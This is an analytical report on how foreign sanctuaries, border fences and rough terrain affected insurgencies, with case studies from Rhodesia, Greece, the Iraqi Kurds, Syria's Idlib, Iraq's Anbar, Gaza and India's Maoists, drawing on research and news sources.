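- Linebarger and Braithwaite (2020), in *Do walls work?*, find that barriers limit the spread of militancy only where a state can realistically patrol them. Rough ground and poor roads make that difficult, and militants prefer such ground anyway.
- Nazli Avdan and Christopher Gelpi, in a study that Newswise describes, find that a fence lowers the yearly chance of a cross-border terrorist attack by 13%, and the relative risk by at least 67%. The two numbers fit together if the first means percentage points, so that a risk of about 19% falls to about 6%.
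- Rosenberg and Avdan (2025) followed 63 extremist groups from 1970 to 2017. Walls generally slowed the spread of their violence, but the effect varied greatly between groups.
- Nanes and Bachus (2021), in *Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict*, find that Israel's barrier reduced attacks but that attackers developed new tactics.

The last three are about terrorism. A leaky fence could hurt an insurgency more than a terrorist group, because an insurgency needs a regular supply of ammunition, while a terrorist group may need to get two people across a border only once. But insurgents are more likely to live in the hills where fences work badly.

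### Turkey in northern Iraq

Turkey tried to cut rebels off from their foreign bases by attacking the bases. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) took up arms against the Turkish state in 1984, in a war that killed some 40,000 people. It had camps in the mountains of northern Iraq, where Baghdad lost control after the 1991 Gulf War. Turkey sent about 35,000 troops into the area in 1995 and launched another large incursion in 1997. Each time, the army destroyed camps and withdrew, and the PKK returned.

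The refuge in Iraq mattered most after 1999, when Turkey captured the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, soon after Syria had expelled him. The PKK called a ceasefire, withdrew most of its fighters to Iraq, and resumed the war from there in 2004. Without that refuge, it might well have ended in 1999.

From 2019 the Turkish army stayed in Iraq instead of withdrawing after each operation. It built dozens of permanent outposts there and used drones to kill PKK commanders, and most of the fighting moved from Turkey into Iraq. Baghdad protested but could not prevent it, and the Kurdish party that ran the border area was a rival of the PKK. This fits Salehyan's pattern of strong states attacking weak hosts. France could not have done the same in Tunisia without causing a much worse crisis than the Sakiet affair.

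In February 2025 Öcalan, still in prison, called on the PKK to disband, and in May it announced that it would. Turkey's campaign had probably made armed struggle look hopeless, but the PKK still had its strongholds in the Qandil mountains, near Iran, and Öcalan's appeal followed political contacts with Ankara. The campaign seems to have made the PKK readier to settle, though only after more than 40 years of war.

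### What it takes to seal a border

Soldiers are the largest requirement for sealing a border. The Morice Line had 30,000 to 80,000 of them on 450 km, or roughly 70 to 180 per kilometre. The same density on the 2,600 km Afghan–Pakistani border would take between 170,000 and 460,000, a range that includes one estimate of 300,000 for the Soviet war. Soldiers guarding a border are unavailable for other work, and in Algeria many spent years behind the wire while the war went on elsewhere.

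Rhodesia, which fought African nationalist rebels until 1980, laid up to 5,500 mines per kilometre along part of its border with Mozambique, denser than the French minefields by Bairstow's totals. It planned a reaction post every ten kilometres but lacked the troops to man them all, so insurgents crossed fairly easily. It could mobilise at most 60,000 people across its entire security forces, and only briefly.

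Open, dry country takes fewer troops per kilometre to defend. Morocco holds a much longer wall than France did with a force usually put at 100,000 or more, or about 40 per kilometre. Forested mountains take more troops, and in Laos the Ho Chi Minh Trail had so many branches that no single line would have covered it. The defender also needs good roads and, ideally, an empty strip behind the fence, which means forcing people from their homes.

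The materials for Morocco's wall are cheap compared with the soldiers who guard it. Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, quotes a document in the CIA's archive that put the wall's cost at $10 million, which can hardly cover more than the earthmoving. An article on a US Department of Defense site calls the whole effort very expensive. Morocco has had soldiers there since 1981 and must keep paying them for as long as the Polisario has a refuge abroad.

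## What happened when rebels gained or lost a friendly neighbour?

Rhodesia began laying mines along its border with Mozambique in May 1974, a month after army officers overthrew the dictatorship in Portugal. Mozambique was still a Portuguese colony, where Rhodesian soldiers had been fighting guerrillas alongside the Portuguese. In June 1975, Mozambique became independent under a movement that supported Rhodesia's rebels.

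When rebels gain or lose a friendly neighbour, researchers can compare the same insurgency before and after the change instead of with insurgencies in other countries. The comparison is still rough, because other major events usually happen in the same year and may explain the result equally well.

### Rhodesia when Zambia was the only host

About 250,000 white people ruled Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Their government had declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid handing power to the black majority. Two nationalist movements, ZAPU and ZANU, fought it. The Soviet Union supplied ZAPU, and ZANU got most of its weapons from China.

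Zambia let both movements use its territory, but for years this helped them little. Cilliers (1985), in *Counterinsurgency in Rhodesia*, describes how ZAPU and its South African allies sent three large groups, 304 fighters in all, across from Zambia in 1967 and 1968. Rhodesian forces killed or captured more than 200 of them. The groups were easy to track, and they entered through a nearly empty valley with nobody to hide among. Hoffman, Taw and Arnold (1991), in *Lessons for Contemporary Counterinsurgencies*, add that police agents inside the movements gave away their plans, and that most villagers either feared the guerrillas or were indifferent to their cause.

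ZANU changed its methods before it found a better neighbour. Its Chinese instructors taught that guerrillas must win over the population before they attack. ZANU got the chance to try this when Frelimo, the movement fighting the Portuguese in Mozambique, gained ground in Tete province, next to north-eastern Rhodesia. Frelimo offered the route through Tete to ZAPU first, but ZAPU was demoralised and split by a leadership quarrel. ZANU had only about 300 trained fighters and sent 60 of them, who spent months hiding arms and food and getting to know the villagers. When they attacked a white farm in December 1972, the army found that its informants in the area had stopped talking.

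ZANU therefore had a useful foreign base at least two years before Mozambique became independent, but the war stayed small. Cilliers reports Rhodesian estimates of 145 guerrillas operating in the north-east at the end of 1973, and between 300 and 400 in the whole country a year later. Over those two years Rhodesian forces killed 468 guerrillas and lost 48 of their own. Villagers fed the guerrillas, but ZANU could not capture arms from the army, and deliveries from China were small and irregular.

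### Rhodesia after 1975

The estimates for later years come from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, and from two sets of CIA notes, *Rhodesia* (1978) and *DCI Briefing Notes*, the second written shortly before Rhodesia's April 1979 election.

| Date | Guerrillas inside Rhodesia |
|---|---|
| End of 1973 | 145, in the north-east |
| End of 1974 | 300 to 400 |
| April 1977 | About 2,350 |
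| 1978 | Nearly 7,000 |
| Early 1979 | About 10,000 |

The number of guerrillas grew nearly thirtyfold in a little over four years. The government's effort grew too, and for the 1979 election it planned to mobilise about 75,000 people, well above the limit of 60,000 given in other estimates.

Mozambique's independence opened the whole eastern border to ZANU, not only the part next to Tete. According to Munguambe (2017), Frelimo then formally allowed ZANU to set up guerrilla bases in Mozambique. Hoffman and colleagues call the use of bases in neighbouring countries the key to the guerrillas' recovery. They point to the aftermath of the assassination of Herbert Chitepo, ZANU's leader in exile, which seems to prove it. Zambia arrested ZANU's commanders and closed its camps there, and the movement suffered badly. ZANU renewed its offensive in 1976, from Mozambique.

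The timing of that episode fits the loss of a host, but it also fits the loss of ZANU's leaders. ZANU lost its camps and its commanders at the same time, while South Africa was imposing a ceasefire, and the new offensive began only after Zambia freed the commanders.

Other changes helped the guerrillas after 1975. The Portuguese collapse persuaded many black Rhodesians that white rule could end, and young people left voluntarily for the training camps. By August 1978 the two movements had about 22,000 trained fighters, 13,000 more in training and 24,000 waiting to start. The coup in Lisbon had both opened Mozambique to these recruits and encouraged them to join.

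The Rhodesian government also made enemies by eventually moving some 750,000 rural people into guarded settlements and punishing whole communities for helping guerrillas. Cilliers thinks most of these people were not yet committed to either movement at the time.

A friendly neighbour was probably necessary for a war on the scale of 1979, but ZAPU's record suggests that it was far from sufficient. ZAPU had Zambia as a base for most of the war and better weapons than ZANU, but it had fewer fighters inside Rhodesia. One reason was that its leader, Joshua Nkomo, kept most of his army in Zambia for a possible fight with ZANU once white rule ended. Another was that ZAPU began serious political work in the villages only in 1978.

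### Raids on the camps

Rhodesia attacked the camps because it could not guard the border. In August 1976 a column of its special forces, disguised as Frelimo soldiers, drove into a camp at Nyadzonya in Mozambique and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,000. Rhodesia called it a guerrilla base, but the UN refugee agency considered it a refugee camp. Raids became frequent in the last two years of the war, and Rhodesian bombers could reach anywhere in Zambia or Mozambique. According to Weapons and Warfare, guerrillas often felt safer inside Rhodesia than near the border in the countries that sheltered them.

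The raids worked best against large formations. ZAPU planned to invade with two motorised columns, supported by tanks and jets, but Rhodesian intelligence learned of the plan and the army destroyed the staging bases. Small groups kept crossing the border on foot. In 1978 the CIA judged that Rhodesian forces could beat almost any band they found but could not stop guerrillas from entering or operating across much of the country.

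The host countries suffered as well. By mid-1979, according to the CIA's *Zimbabwe-Rhodesia* (1979), Mozambique and Zambia were sheltering more than 130,000 Rhodesian refugees while short of food themselves. Livestock diseases were spreading across the borders because the war had wrecked Rhodesia's veterinary services. In 1978 Zambia resumed sending exports through Rhodesia after refusing to do so for five years. Cilliers says the raids forced this decision, while the CIA attributes it to congestion on Zambia's other railway and at the port it served.

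### The pressure to settle

Rhodesia also relied on a powerful neighbour, South Africa. In March 1976 Mozambique cut all transport links, which left Rhodesia dependent on two railway lines to South Africa, as Weapons and Warfare's *Rhodesian SAS hit the Fuel Depot in Beira, Mozambique* describes. South Africa did not want the war to spread. More than 20,000 Cuban troops were in Angola, and Weapons and Warfare's *Special Forces Hit ZANLA Base at Nyadzonya* explains that the South African government feared they would move into Mozambique too. That year South Africa held up fuel and ammunition bound for Rhodesia, and in September the Rhodesian prime minister, Ian Smith, accepted majority rule in principle.

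Smith then tried to share power with black leaders who had no guerrilla armies. Study of Internal Conflict's *Rhodesian Bush War 1965–80* (2023), an American military study, says South Africa enforced sanctions and cut off Rhodesia's fuel, forcing the government into the peace talks of 1979. That date is doubtful, because the CIA reported in August 1979 that South African grants were still covering about half of Rhodesia's direct defence spending, which would be around $200 million a year. The cut-off seems to have happened mostly in 1976. South Africa's money then kept the war going for three more years, and Smith's government must have known that the money could stop.

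Rhodesia's economy had shrunk by 13% in four years, partly because of sanctions and weak demand for its minerals. About 12% of white Rhodesians had officially emigrated between 1975 and 1978, and many others had left on long holidays and might never return. The government drew its officers and pilots mostly from white men, so it could not survive emigration on this scale for long.

The guerrillas' hosts also wanted the war to end. At the talks in London in late 1979, ZANU's leader, Robert Mugabe, was inclined to reject the British terms and fight on. President Samora Machel of Mozambique let him know that ZANU could not rely on its bases in Mozambique if he did. President Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia pressed Nkomo in the same way. Both guerrilla leaders signed in December, and Mugabe won the election that followed.

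Mozambique helped ZANU become a serious force and then helped decide when it had to stop fighting. Mugabe thought a longer war would have brought a more complete victory. He may have been right, but Hoffman and colleagues point out that Rhodesia's armed forces had always prevented the guerrillas from winning outright, and ZANU would have had little chance of an outright win without Mozambique.

### Greece, 1949

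The Greek communists lost a friendly neighbour, Yugoslavia, shortly before their defeat in 1949. Their Democratic Army had fought the royal government from the northern mountains since 1946, with help from Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria. In 1948 Stalin broke with Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, and the Greek party sided with Stalin, although Tito was its main supplier. According to History Today's *The Greek Civil War Ends*, Yugoslav aid stopped as a result, Tito closed the border in July 1949, and the Greek army won the decisive battle in the Grammos mountains the next month.

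The war had been turning against the rebels for more than a year before Tito's decision, so the order of events alone does not show that his decision caused their defeat. The United States began supporting the government in March 1947, when the economy had collapsed and the army, according to Harris's *Instilling Aggressiveness*, could not defeat the insurgents in battle. American officers gave advice on operations as well as equipment. Military Wiki's *Greek Civil War* gives peak strengths of 232,500 government troops and 26,000 rebels, a ratio of about nine to one. The government also moved roughly 700,000 villagers out of the mountains, which deprived the rebels of food, information and recruits.

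The rebels made their own position worse. Party officials had pressed their commander, Markos Vafiadis, to capture towns near the border as a seat for a communist government, but his guerrillas could not hold them. The party then removed him as a defeatist. His rival Nikos Zachariadis took over and, in early 1949, committed the army to defending territory, a poor plan for a force with few heavy weapons and no aircraft. The party also endorsed self-determination for Macedonians, which many Greeks saw as an offer to give away part of the country.

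By the spring of 1949 the government had cleared southern Greece, hundreds of kilometres from Yugoslavia, according to Weapons and Warfare. Tito's closure of the border can hardly explain that. But Yugoslav aid had been shrinking since 1948, and according to Wikipedia's *Operation Pyrsos* it ended in February 1949, so the rebels may already have been short of supplies.

In August the army attacked the two remaining strongholds, Vitsi and Grammos. At Vitsi it suffered 256 casualties in five days, while 1,182 rebels died. More than 1,000 wounded rebels crossed into Albania, so the rebels still had one open border when they lost this pitched battle.

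Albania's closure may have mattered more. In 1948 the army surrounded the rebels at Grammos, but they escaped through Albania and reappeared in Greece at Vitsi. When Grammos fell in August 1949, the Albanian leader, Enver Hoxha, also cut off his help, and the rebels who fled across the border could not return to fight. The rebels declared a ceasefire in October.

If Tito had kept the border open, the Democratic Army might have had somewhere to recover from Grammos and could perhaps have returned to raiding, but it would still have faced an American-backed army nine times its size. Losing its neighbours' support explains why the war ended in 1949 instead of dragging on. The Democratic Army's defeats in the main battles had more to do with conditions inside Greece.

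### The Iraqi Kurds, 1974–75

In Iraq, losing a friendly neighbour had a much more direct effect. Mustafa Barzani had led Kurdish revolts in the northern mountains since the 1940s. Iran had supported him on and off since 1964, largely to weaken the government in Baghdad. In March 1974 Barzani went to war again, with money and arms from Iran and a smaller, secret contribution from the United States.

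Barzani's earlier revolts had worn down weak governments, but he now faced a stronger one, which had nationalised its oil just before the price soared and had bought Soviet tanks, artillery and aircraft. Its offensive in summer 1974 eventually involved about 80% of the army. The Kurds had machine guns, light mortars and rifles, some from the First World War. Korn's *The Last Years of Mustafa Barzani* (1994) says that Barzani had 100,000 fighters by 1975. The CIA's *The Implications of the Iran–Iraq Agreement* (1975) counts 30,000 regulars, so most of the others were probably part-time.

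Iran joined the fighting in August to stop the offensive. *Iraqi Charge of Use of US Missiles in Iraq* (Hyland 1974), a State Department memorandum, lists the forces Iran had deployed by mid-November. One battalion of long-range guns was shelling Iraqi positions from the Iranian side of the border. Two more artillery battalions were inside Iraq, along with mortar platoons, anti-aircraft batteries and two units with surface-to-air missiles. At first the Shah had to authorise each cross-border bombardment himself, but from late October local Iranian commanders could fire when the Kurds asked.

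The Shah kept all this equipment in the hands of his own soldiers. Iran had a large Kurdish population, and according to Hyland the Shah wanted the revolt to continue but not to succeed. A US House committee later found that American leaders had also "hoped that our clients would not prevail".

On 6 March 1975, in Algiers, the Shah and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, agreed to settle their border disputes. Iraq accepted the Shah's claim that the border ran down the middle of the Shatt al-Arab, the river that gave Iran's main oil refinery access to the sea. In return the Shah dropped the Kurds. The revolt was over within four weeks:

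- On 6 March the Shah gave the order to end all aid as he stepped off the plane in Tehran. Iraq began an all-out offensive almost at once.
- On 11 March he told Barzani in person. Barzani told his advisers that he would go back to guerrilla war, and sent his two sons to regroup the fighters.
- Around 13 March the Shah arranged a ceasefire, to last until the end of the month.
- On 18 March Barzani told his commanders that he could not go on. Nearly all of them agreed that they could not fight without an open border.
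- On 1 April the ceasefire expired. Iraqi troops occupied the rest of the Kurdish region and met little resistance.

### Why the Kurds collapsed so quickly

To keep the Iraqi army back, the Kurds depended on guns and missiles that belonged to Iran, and they lost these weapons when the Iranian gunners went home. ZANU's fighters could at least keep their rifles when Zambia closed its camps.

The Kurds had also stopped fighting as guerrillas and were defending a front. Behind it were hundreds of thousands of civilians who had left the cities to join the revolt. Guerrillas who run short of ammunition can scatter and wait, but the Kurds could not leave the front without exposing these civilians. Many families were already refugees in Iran, where the Shah could decide what happened to them.

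No other neighbour could replace Iran. Turkey had closed its border, and the Iraqi army stood between the Kurds and most of Syria.

Barzani's judgement may have mattered as much as the supplies. The CIA believed that the Kurds had hidden large amounts of ammunition in the mountains and that about a third of the regulars meant to fight on as guerrillas. Barzani was 72 and unwell, and could no longer march through the night. Some Kurds thought he could not bear to let anyone else lead. His aide and doctor, Mahmoud Osman, broke with him for giving up. Without Iranian help, the Kurds could not hold the front. Some resistance was still possible, although few people at the meeting on 18 March thought it worth much.

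The Shah may also have ended his support because the Kurds were losing. In earlier years they had usually retaken lost ground in winter, when snow hampered the Iraqi army, but this time they failed, even with Iranian artillery. An American diplomat in ADST's *Wait Til Winter* (2017), a collection of oral history, recalls that by the spring the Iraqis were steadily pushing them towards the Iranian border. The CIA thought the Shah had to choose between a much larger commitment, with the risk of open war, and a deal while he still had something to trade. Such reverse causation, in which rebels lose support because they are losing the war, makes RAND's counts of withdrawn support hard to interpret. But the Kurds' losses cannot fully explain the Shah's decision, because he also won a border he had wanted for years and hoped for better relations with Arab governments. If the Kurds had been doing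 better, he might still have made a deal but demanded more in return.

### How the Kurds resumed the war

Small Kurdish groups were fighting again by 1976. One was a new party under Jalal Talabani, with help from Syria, which the CIA had thought unlikely to arm the Kurds. Barzani's sons rebuilt the old party. Ali Askari, the one commander who had asked on 18 March for time to consult his troops, also returned to the mountains. These groups could harass the government but held little territory.

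Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, which gave Iran, now under a revolutionary government, a strong reason to support the Kurds again. By 1987 the Kurds controlled much of the countryside. As the war was ending in 1988, the Iraqi army turned on them, destroyed thousands of villages and used poison gas. After the Gulf War of 1991, American, British and French aircraft kept Iraqi forces away from part of the north, and the Kurds have governed themselves there ever since.

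The fortunes of Iraq's Kurds rose or fell with foreign protection several times in less than 20 years, which is better evidence than their collapse in 1975 alone. Some of the turning points, such as Saddam's invasions of Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990, had little to do with how the Kurds were doing. But the invasions also drew Iraqi troops away from the north or weakened the army, so the effect of foreign help is hard to separate from the effect of a distracted or weakened enemy.

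### Idlib and the fall of Assad

Idlib, a province in north-western Syria, was an internal refuge for the country's rebels, but by 2020 a foreign army was protecting it. The Syrian government had won back most of the country with help from Russia, Iran and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah, and early that year its troops were advancing into Idlib. Turkey, which did not want another wave of refugees, sent thousands of soldiers and attacked Syrian government forces. In March 2020 it agreed a ceasefire with Russia, and the front lines then barely moved for more than four years.

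The strongest group in Idlib was Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), which had broken with al-Qaeda in 2016. It used the quiet years to set up a local administration, train its fighters and build its own drones. Turkey officially listed it as a terrorist organisation and gave most of its direct support to another rebel coalition, the Syrian National Army.

HTS attacked on 27 November 2024. Days later, Chatham House's *What next for Syria, Assad and HTS?* (2024) said the regime might fall, but that toppling it would be difficult because HTS had limited numbers and long supply lines from Idlib. The rebels took Damascus on 8 December, and President Bashar al-Assad fled to Russia.

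Analysts disagree about how much Turkey contributed to Assad's fall. The German research institute SWP (2025) lists Turkish support for the rebels among the main causes, alongside Israel's strikes on Iran and Hezbollah and Russia's preoccupation with Ukraine. Chatham House's *The fall of President Bashar al-Assad is a blow to Iran* (2024) stresses that Syrians overthrew him themselves and that no foreign government imposed the change. SWP reports that the Turkish government blamed Assad, arguing that he had wasted years of relative calm when he could have rebuilt the country.

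Turkey had protected Idlib since 2020, but the regime did not fall until 2024. Turkish protection explains why Idlib still had a rebel army that could launch an offensive, but not why the offensive succeeded when it did. Turkey's position did shift somewhat in 2024, since it seems to have approved of the attack, and the Syrian National Army attacked at the same time. But Assad's position changed more. Israel had spent a year attacking Hezbollah and the Iranian-organised militias that made up much of his ground forces, and Russia had moved equipment to Ukraine. RUSI's *The Fall of Bashar al-Assad and Syria's Unfinished Business* argues that HTS chose its timing for that reason.

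Corruption had also weakened the government. It left little for the soldiers, many of them conscripts, and they did not want to fight. Outside Aleppo the main defending unit, Regiment 46, collapsed, according to New Lines' *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo*. *Explaining the Collapse of Syria's Assad Regime* (Dzulhisham, 2024) gives the weakness of the state and the fragmentation of Assad's authority as much weight as his allies' failure to respond. Russian air power had rescued Assad in 2015, when his army was also in poor condition, which suggests that his allies' absence in 2024 was decisive. But the army retreated too quickly in 2024 for Russia to step in as it had in 2015.

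### Why one label covers such different wars

The Greek rebels and the Iraqi Kurds both lost their foreign support and then lost the war, but the loss of support mattered far more in Iraq. The Greek army was already winning before Tito closed the border, and American aid would probably have beaten the rebels in any case. The Kurds were losing slowly until the Shah withdrew his support, and then they lost everything in less than a month. A table that labelled both cases "state support withdrawn" would be correct but would not show this difference.

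The time between a change of neighbour and its result also varied widely. Mozambique had been independent for four and a half years when the Rhodesian war ended, and Idlib had been under Turkish protection for almost five when Damascus fell. The two losses took effect within weeks. This is roughly what one would expect, since it takes years to recruit and train an army but only weeks of fighting to use up its ammunition. Rebels can withstand a loss, though, and the Tamil Tigers fought on for more than two decades after India stopped helping them. They had a substitute for India's help, which the Kurds lacked when they lost Iran's, and this difference matters more than the loss itself.

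In each of the four wars, as in Angola, the government also had outside support, from South Africa, the United States, the Soviet Union, or Russia and Iran together. A table listing only the rebels' support would show Idlib as a success for Turkish protection and omit the four years in which that protection produced no victory.

Adding more cases would not isolate the effect of gaining or losing a host, because the neighbour's decision often had the same cause as other changes that affected the rebels. The coup in Lisbon opened Mozambique's border to ZANU and also convinced young Rhodesians that white rule could fall. The quarrel between Tito and Stalin cut off the Greek rebels and also divided their party. The Kurdish case is the most useful of the four because Iran's policy changed more than once, for different reasons each time, and the Kurds' strength changed with it.

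## Can mountains, forests or cities replace a foreign base?

The Iraqi Kurds gave up within a month of losing Iran's support, even though they had some of the best terrain for guerrilla war in the Middle East. India's Maoists fought on in the forests for more than half a century with no foreign base and no significant foreign sponsor. An internal refuge can keep some rebels alive without a friendly neighbour, but it has seldom been enough for them to win, partly because they still need supplies from outside the refuge.

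### What rough country gives rebels

Trees hide people from aircraft, and ridges hide them from soldiers on the ground. Trucks and armoured vehicles have to keep to a few roads, which are easy to mine. A hilltop garrison must get its water, food and ammunition by helicopter or along a road that also needs guards. An army can therefore supply only a few such posts, and rebels can walk between them.

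But forests and mountains don't supply cartridges, antibiotics or cash, and a large force will struggle even to feed itself there. If each person eats a kilogram of food a day, a porter who carries 30 kg from farms three days' walk away eats 6 kg on the round trip and delivers 24 kg. A band of 40 then needs ten porters on the path at any time, which a few friendly villages could provide. A force of 2,000 needs 500 porters, and the farms have to grow a surplus for all 2,500 people. More than 80 porters would have to set out every day, and an army would probably notice an operation of that size.

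Che Guevara's last campaign failed at a much smaller scale. In late 1966 he took about 50 people into the wooded canyons of south-eastern Bolivia. Hardly any peasants joined him, and some told the army where he was. Soldiers also found the caches where he had hidden his asthma medicine. They caught and shot him in October 1967.

### Mountains and the outbreak of war

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, note that new insurgencies are small, often a few hundred people. A government could destroy them fairly easily if it knew who and where they were, so anything that helps rebels hide should make civil war more likely. They tested this on 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. A country that was about half mountainous and otherwise typical had a 13.2% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 6.5% for a similar country with no mountains.

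Income made a bigger difference. The chance over a decade was 18% for a country near the poor end of the scale and 1% for one near the rich end. Fearon and Laitin think this is mostly because richer states have better police and more roads in the countryside. If so, mountains protect rebels mainly where the state is already weak.

Mountains may contribute to civil war through the ethnic groups that live there as well as by hiding rebels. Carter, Shaver and Wright (2019), in *Places to hide*, argue that rugged land kept communities apart for centuries and made them harder to repress, so more distinct ethnic groups survived there. Governments later tended to exclude these groups from power. By their estimate, this exclusion accounts for up to 40% of rugged terrain's effect on civil war. If so, rebels who flee to mountains where they have no kin would get less help from the terrain than its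 average effect implies.

The statistical evidence for an effect of mountains is also weaker than Fearon and Laitin's numbers suggest. They measure the mountainous share of a whole country, but the fighting may be hundreds of kilometres from the mountains. Buhaug and Lujala (2005), in *Accounting for Scale*, criticise the whole field for this and call the evidence that terrain affects civil war generally weak. When they measured the war zone itself, rougher zones had slightly shorter wars, though the difference could be chance. *Local Determinants of African Civil Wars, 1970-2001* divides Africa into squares 100 km across and finds that wars over territory were more likely in thinly populated areas near a border and far from the capital, but without much rough terrain. Tollefsen and Buhaug (2015), in *Insurgency and Inaccessibility*, still found no scientific consensus on the effect of terrain.

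### Lasting without winning

Distance from the capital seems to prolong civil wars more reliably than mountains do. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Buhaug, Gates and Lujala, 2009) finds that wars last substantially longer when they take place far from the government's main stronghold, along remote international borders, or in regions with valuable minerals. The border result may partly reflect foreign sanctuary, so it doesn't show the effect of remoteness alone.

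The effect of forests is more disputed. Collier, Hoeffler and Soderbom, in *On the Duration of Civil War*, find that extensive forest makes wars longer but no more likely to start. Rustad, Rød and colleagues (2008), in *Foliage and Fighting*, found no general link between forest inside the war zones and how long wars lasted. They add that one or two cases produced many of the significant results.

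Buhaug and colleagues base their theory on a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength into its chance of winning. In the simplest version, a side's chance is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Suppose an army is ten times as strong as the rebels near the capital, but distance and bad roads cut its usable strength in the hills to 2.5 times theirs. The rebels' chance in a fight would be:

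- 1 / (1 + 2.5) ≈ 29% in the hills
- 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9% near the capital

Rebels in the hills can avoid most fights, so they may last for decades. But to take power, they usually have to come down and fight where the army is strongest and they are far from their own base. Some have succeeded, as Castro's rebels did from the Sierra Maestra in Cuba.

This would explain why Lyall and Wilson found that terrain made no clear difference to who won. In their estimates, governments did slightly better on higher ground, though the difference was well within the margin of error. But they measured roughness by average altitude, so a high plain counts as rough, while the swamps of the Mekong delta, where the Viet Cong hid for years, count as easy country. Their list also leaves out small wars, and rebels in flat country probably need other advantages, such as popularity or a rich sponsor, to last long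 enough to be counted. Comparing them with mountain rebels would then make mountains look less useful than they are.

Surviving in the hills helps insurgents more against a foreign army, because a foreign army can withdraw. Lyall and Wilson estimate that in wars between 1918 and 2005, foreign occupiers were 59% less likely to win than governments fighting at home.

### Guerrillas without a base

Carlos Marighella, a Brazilian communist, thought that guerrillas could do without a refuge in the usual sense. His *Minimanual of the Urban Guerrilla* (1969) describes groups of four or five people who live ordinary lives in a big city, steal their weapons, and pay for the war by robbing banks. They have no rear area and no fixed bases beyond the occasional house with a workshop. They rely on surprise, on knowing the streets better than the police, and on disappearing into the crowd after an attack.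 Marighella expected the government to respond with raids and arrests that would turn the public against it. He meant urban attacks to tie down troops while a rural guerrilla army, which would decide the war, formed elsewhere.

That rural army never became a significant force in Brazil. In September 1969 Marighella's organisation helped kidnap the American ambassador and exchanged him for 15 prisoners. Two months later the police tortured some Dominican friars who were in contact with Marighella, used them to set a trap, and shot him in São Paulo. By the mid-1970s the organisation no longer existed.

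The Tupamaros did better for a while in Uruguay, a mostly urban country with few places to hide outside Montevideo. They robbed banks, kidnapped officials and embarrassed the government for several years. When the army took over the campaign against them in 1972, it broke them within months, largely with information from prisoners, many of whom it tortured. The repression Marighella had predicted followed, and the armed forces seized power in 1973, but by then the guerrillas were in prison. Military rule lasted until 1985.

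Fearon and Laitin argue that cities are dangerous for rebels because residents can denounce a neighbour without anyone finding out. In a village, everyone knows who has been talking to the police, so rebels can credibly threaten informers. They had found earlier that ethnic groups with no rural base were far less likely to be in violent conflict with the state. Some urban fighters have had more success, such as the Jewish underground in Palestine, which operated largely in towns before Britain gave up its mandate in 1948. But most Jewish residents would not inform on it, and Britain was short of money and wanted to leave.

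### Al-Qaeda in Iraq

Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which later became Islamic State, lost several urban and rural refuges in the western province of Anbar. In 2004 it and other groups controlled the city of Fallujah. That November more than 10,000 American and Iraqi troops attacked. Most residents had already fled, so the defenders had few civilians to hide among, and well over 1,000 of them died. The group's leader, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, escaped, and many of its fighters moved to Ramadi, the provincial capital. In August 2006 an American Marine intelligence officer judged that al-Qaeda had become the dominant organisation in Anbar.

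Al-Qaeda in Iraq lost Ramadi within about nine months. The group had killed tribal leaders and taken over smuggling routes that the tribes relied on for income, and in September 2006 a number of sheikhs turned against it. Thousands of their men joined the police. They could identify the fighters, which American soldiers had never been able to do reliably. The Americans also moved out of their large bases into small posts inside the city, so residents who talked to them had some protection.

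The fighters then retreated to the countryside, including the thinly populated land around Lake Tharthar. In the summer of 2007 several dozen gathered south of Ramadi to retake the city, but an American patrol ran into them first. Rural tribes were also changing sides, and most of the survivors went north, towards Mosul.

Foreign help continued during this collapse. Captured records list about 600 foreign fighters who entered Iraq through Syria in the year to August 2007. But the route across the border did little for the group once people in Anbar were willing to identify its members. A foreign base later helped it recover. After 2011 it gained territory in Syria during the civil war there, and in 2014 it took Fallujah and Mosul.

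### Gaza's tunnels

Hamas, the Palestinian movement that has ruled Gaza since 2007, built its refuge underground. Early in 2024 Israeli officials estimated that its tunnels ran for 560 to 720 km, beneath a strip of land about 40 km long. Israel and Egypt had blockaded Gaza for more than 16 years, so Hamas could not count on new supplies in a war. It stored weapons in the tunnels and made many of its own rockets, using Iranian money and expertise, and parts smuggled from Egypt.

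Few insurgents could copy this. Hamas built most of the tunnels while it was a government with taxes, cement and control of the ground above. A movement already in hiding would struggle to dig even a few kilometres unnoticed.

Israel invaded Gaza in October 2023, after Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Over the next two years, Israel killed most of Hamas's leaders. Gaza's health ministry counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead by the truce of October 2025. Hamas's tunnels protected fighters but not the people living above them. Hostages held underground also made the army more cautious about destroying tunnels. Hamas came out of the war much weaker, but still armed and in control of part of Gaza.

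The truce has mostly held for more than a year, with Israeli troops on one side of a "yellow line" and Hamas on the other. On 18 November 2026, tanks crossed into the Hamas-held side and took up positions east of the Nuseirat refugee camp to target a suspected tunnel (Al-Monitor, *Israel army launches ground operation in Hamas-controlled area of Gaza*, 2026). The raid ended the next day. In *Israel says it concludes Gaza tank raid*, al-Mughrabi (2026) calls it the highest-profile ground incursion across the line since the truce. Ben Kimon (2026), in *החיכוך גובר*, an Israeli news report, says that the army and the security service took more than 12 hours to destroy the tunnel, and that Hamas is still rebuilding its forces.

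Clearing tunnels is slow even during a truce. Israel's army said in September that it had dismantled over 26 km since the truce, according to i24NEWS's *Over 26 kilometers of underground tunnels dismantled by the IDF in Gaza* (2026). That is about 80 metres a day. By December it put the total destroyed around the southern city of Khan Younis at about 60 km, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ЦАХАЛ* (2026). These figures all come from Israel, and nobody outside Hamas knows how much remains.

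### India's Maoists

The Maoist revolt in India began in 1967 at Naxalbari, a village in West Bengal, which is why Indians call the rebels Naxalites. It spread through the forests of central and eastern India, home to many of the country's poor tribal peoples. The rebels took most of their guns from the police and collected money from contractors and traders. In April 2010 they killed 76 police in a single ambush. *End of the Red Corridor* (Srivastava, 2026), an admiring account of the government's campaign, reports Maoist violence in 96 districts that year. By 2024 the number of affected districts had fallen to 38.

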